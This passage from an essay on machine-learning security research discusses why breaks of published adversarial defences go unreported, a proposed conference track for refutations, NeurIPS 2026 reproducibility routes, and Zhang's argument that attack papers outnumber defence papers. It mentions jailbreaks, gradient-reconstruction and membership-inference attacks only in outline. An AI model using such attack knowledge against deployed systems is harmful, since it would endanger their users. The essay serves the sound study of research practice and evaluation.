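Carlini gives one reason in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. People who know that a break is easy, he says, "are not going to write the papers and say it's easy". An experienced attacker learns little from another routine success, and reviewers may not find it novel.

Schaeffer and colleagues give several examples from machine learning in general. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned version of the standard one. He said the field wouldn't value a paper about it, and reported it only on Twitter. Another submitted a critique to a journal that invites reproducibility studies and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. A peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations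 as the original.

A privacy defence shows the same imbalance. In 2022, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave an outstanding-paper award to a paper claiming that training models on a condensed version of a dataset protects privacy "for free". Carlini and two colleagues replied that statistical tests showed the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that DP-SGD, the standard method, did better. They also objected that the privacy proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the original paper from the conference proceedings and the reply as a preprint.

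Critiques of many papers at once do better than critiques of one. ICML published the re-test of the 2018 ICLR defences, and a study that re-examined more than 16 papers on reinforcement learning won an award. An attacker who has broken one defence therefore has a reason to wait for enough others to support a general lesson, while readers go on trusting the paper. Carlini knew of more than 200 defence papers in 2018, but the four batches re-tested up to 2022 contained only 41 defences. Other researchers have also broken single defences, so the actual gap between defences published and defences re-tested is smaller, though probably still large.

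Researchers who break defences can also make enemies. Carlini (2024) published *Why I attack* in June 2024 to answer Ben Zhao, a computer science professor who had criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini wrote that he attacks systems because he enjoys solving puzzles, not because of a fundamental desire to do good. If re-testing depends on people who enjoy it, they will choose the defences that interest them, which may not be the most widely used.

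Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques. Their examples show that good critiques can go unrewarded, but not how often.

### A track for refutations and critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the large machine-learning conferences create a separate track for papers that challenge earlier work. They doubt that better reviewing could catch enough errors before publication. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. A critic can spend much longer on a paper after it appears.

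Reviewers in the new track would ask whether a critique is correct, addresses a central claim, helps improve later research, and matters to the field. They would also check that the original authors had heard the objections and had a chance to reply. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it challenges, and would probably pilot the track first. The proposal cites as a precedent the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organisers created in 2021 partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work.

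One objection to the track is that main tracks already accept important refutations. They do accept some large studies, but that doesn't help someone who has broken a single defence. Two other objections are that the track would encourage petty or hostile papers and that refutations can themselves be wrong, as the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" case shows. Schaeffer and colleagues answer both with strict review and a right of reply. When a refutation is an attack on a defence, reviewers can guard against error more simply by running the altered inputs through the original code.

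They would judge a critique partly by how influential the criticised paper is. A correct break of a little-known defence might then earn nothing, even though a company could be using that defence. They don't discuss this weakness. A conference could address it by publishing short notices, perhaps a page each, that give the claim, the new accuracy and the attack code. Committee members would check only whether the attack works.

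NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025. Li (2025) took up the idea that September in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, after finding critical errors in the proofs of two published papers. Li suggested hosting the track on the preprint site arXiv. No major machine-learning conference appears to have created such a track, but NeurIPS has made two related changes for its 2026 meeting.

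| Route | What it accepts | Obstacles for someone who has broken one defence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refutations track | Substantial challenges to earlier conference papers, including results that reproduce but mislead | Not yet adopted; favours influential targets |
| "Negative Results" papers in the NeurIPS main track | Papers whose main contribution is to understand a negative result | High bar for significance and originality |
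| Reproducibility track at NeurIPS | Confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce | Covers only papers from 2025 onwards in top machine-learning conferences and journals |

NeurIPS (2026) gives two papers as examples of its negative-results category. One proves that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other shows that the classical explanation of why models work on new data doesn't fit deep learning. Both changed how researchers thought about a whole subject, so a paper reporting a bug in one defence's test code would be unlikely to qualify.

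The reproducibility track is a better fit. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the track grew out of a challenge that began in 2018, and its organisers value a careful study that fails to reproduce a result as much as one that confirms it. They also invite studies that test how far a claim extends beyond the original setting. A study that reproduces a defence's figures and then shows that they don't hold up under a better attack could probably qualify.

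However, the track is still an experiment. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires authors to get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR first, and the conference doesn't include it in its own proceedings. A paper on Sabre would be out of scope both because Sabre appeared in 2024 and because it appeared at a security conference. The organisers planned to announce the accepted papers on 7 October 2026, so it is too early to say whether the track will lead to more re-tests of defences.

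### Whether defences face a stricter standard

Rewarding researchers for breaking defences could make an existing imbalance worse. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field already favours attackers. He classified the work cited in 16 systematisation papers (surveys that organise what is known about an area). After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. He also looked at 21 other surveys, and the ratio averaged 2.15 across the 15 for which he could calculate it.

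The ratio depends strongly on where the papers appeared.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

The last row is Zhang's totals minus the first two rows. He argues that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slow or inaccurate. The last row slightly supports his view. About 25% of the defence papers appeared outside security and AI venues, compared with 19% of the attack papers, as one would expect if defences were harder to publish in those venues. But the row mixes preprints with peer-reviewed work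 in other fields, so the difference could have other explanations.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on a few surveys. A survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a survey of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio for all 16 surveys together is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. Zhang replies that most of the surveys cite more attacks than defences, which is true of 12 of the 16 in his table (his text says 11). That supports the claim that this sample is imbalanced, but the size of the imbalance depends on which subjects people chose to survey.

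Citation counts also can't show how reviewers judged submissions. A conference that receives 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers and accepts a fifth of each will publish 40 attacks and 20 defences, a ratio of 2 to 1, without any bias. Another conference might receive 100 of each and publish 20 attacks and 10 defences, which is the same ratio even though it accepted attacks at twice the rate. To tell these cases apart, Zhang would need the number of submissions of each kind as well as the decisions. Even then, a difference in acceptance rates might be due to the quality of the papers. The counts also depend on which papers survey authors chose to cite, as he acknowledges.

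Reviewers also have good reason to ask for more evidence from a defence than from an attack, because a single altered photograph can prove an attacker's claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove a defender's. Zhang himself describes defensive claims as implicitly universal and attack claims as existential, so it is fair for reviewers to treat the two differently. It would be unfair to reject a defence for failing outside its stated threat model, or to demand that a defence against one kind of attack stop every other kind too.

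Published results offer a rough test of the argument. If reviewers were harder on defences than on attacks, accepted defences should hold up better than accepted attacks, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite. Most of the defences in the 2018 ICLR batch failed when re-tested, whereas nearly all the published jailbreak attacks that AI agents rebuilt worked about as well as reported. The comparison is imperfect, because repeating an attack in its original setting is much easier than defending against a new one. Still, it gives no sign that conferences have been too strict about evidence for defences. IEEE S&P, where Zhang counts three attack papers for every defence paper, accepted Sabre.

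### Overstated attacks and partial defences

Zhang is more convincing when he argues that attack papers exaggerate. An author may prove that an attack is possible and then describe it as a serious threat to deployed systems, a much broader claim. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients instead of their data, and some attacks reconstruct the data from those gradients. Zhang cites a survey finding that such attacks are often strongest when each gradient comes from a single training example, a condition that favours the attacker. Another survey found that simple measures, such as sending less precise gradients, can reduce some of these attacks, although developers have to tune them carefully to keep the model accurate. A third found that many papers on membership inference attacks against language models had reported strong results despite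 weak controls.

Reviewers could therefore ask attack authors for some of what they ask of defence authors. Researchers who claim a practical threat should state what access the attacker needs, test the attack under ordinary conditions, and report how well it works against a few simple countermeasures. Researchers who claim only to break a particular defence need less evidence, because they only have to show that the stated claim about that defence is false.

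More defence papers would not necessarily make systems safer. Zhang concedes that the main obstacle may be deploying existing defences, since they can slow a system down or require new hardware. Companies may also use defences they never publish. He leaves open how the field should reward defensive work.

One way is to give credit for partial defences with modest claims. The purification method that uses a generative model was reported to have almost 70% robust accuracy. Had the claim been 30%, the re-test by Croce and colleagues would have supported it, and the method would count as a partial success. RobustBench's ranking already works this way for ordinary classifiers, since a model that loses a few points to a new attack moves down the list but stays on it.

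Making attacks take more effort also has some value. A filter that forces an attacker to make 1,000 attempts instead of 10 won't stop a patient attacker, but it may give a company time to notice the attack. Researchers who propose such a filter should claim the increase in effort, not a block rate, and test that claim with attacks designed for the filter.

Finally, surviving an attack by outsiders could count in a defence's favour. A team that spends a month failing to break a defence now has little to publish. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS accepts rigorous confirmations, so the team could report there what it tried and how far the accuracy fell. The report would give the defence's developers independent support for their claim, and later attackers would know which approaches had already failed.
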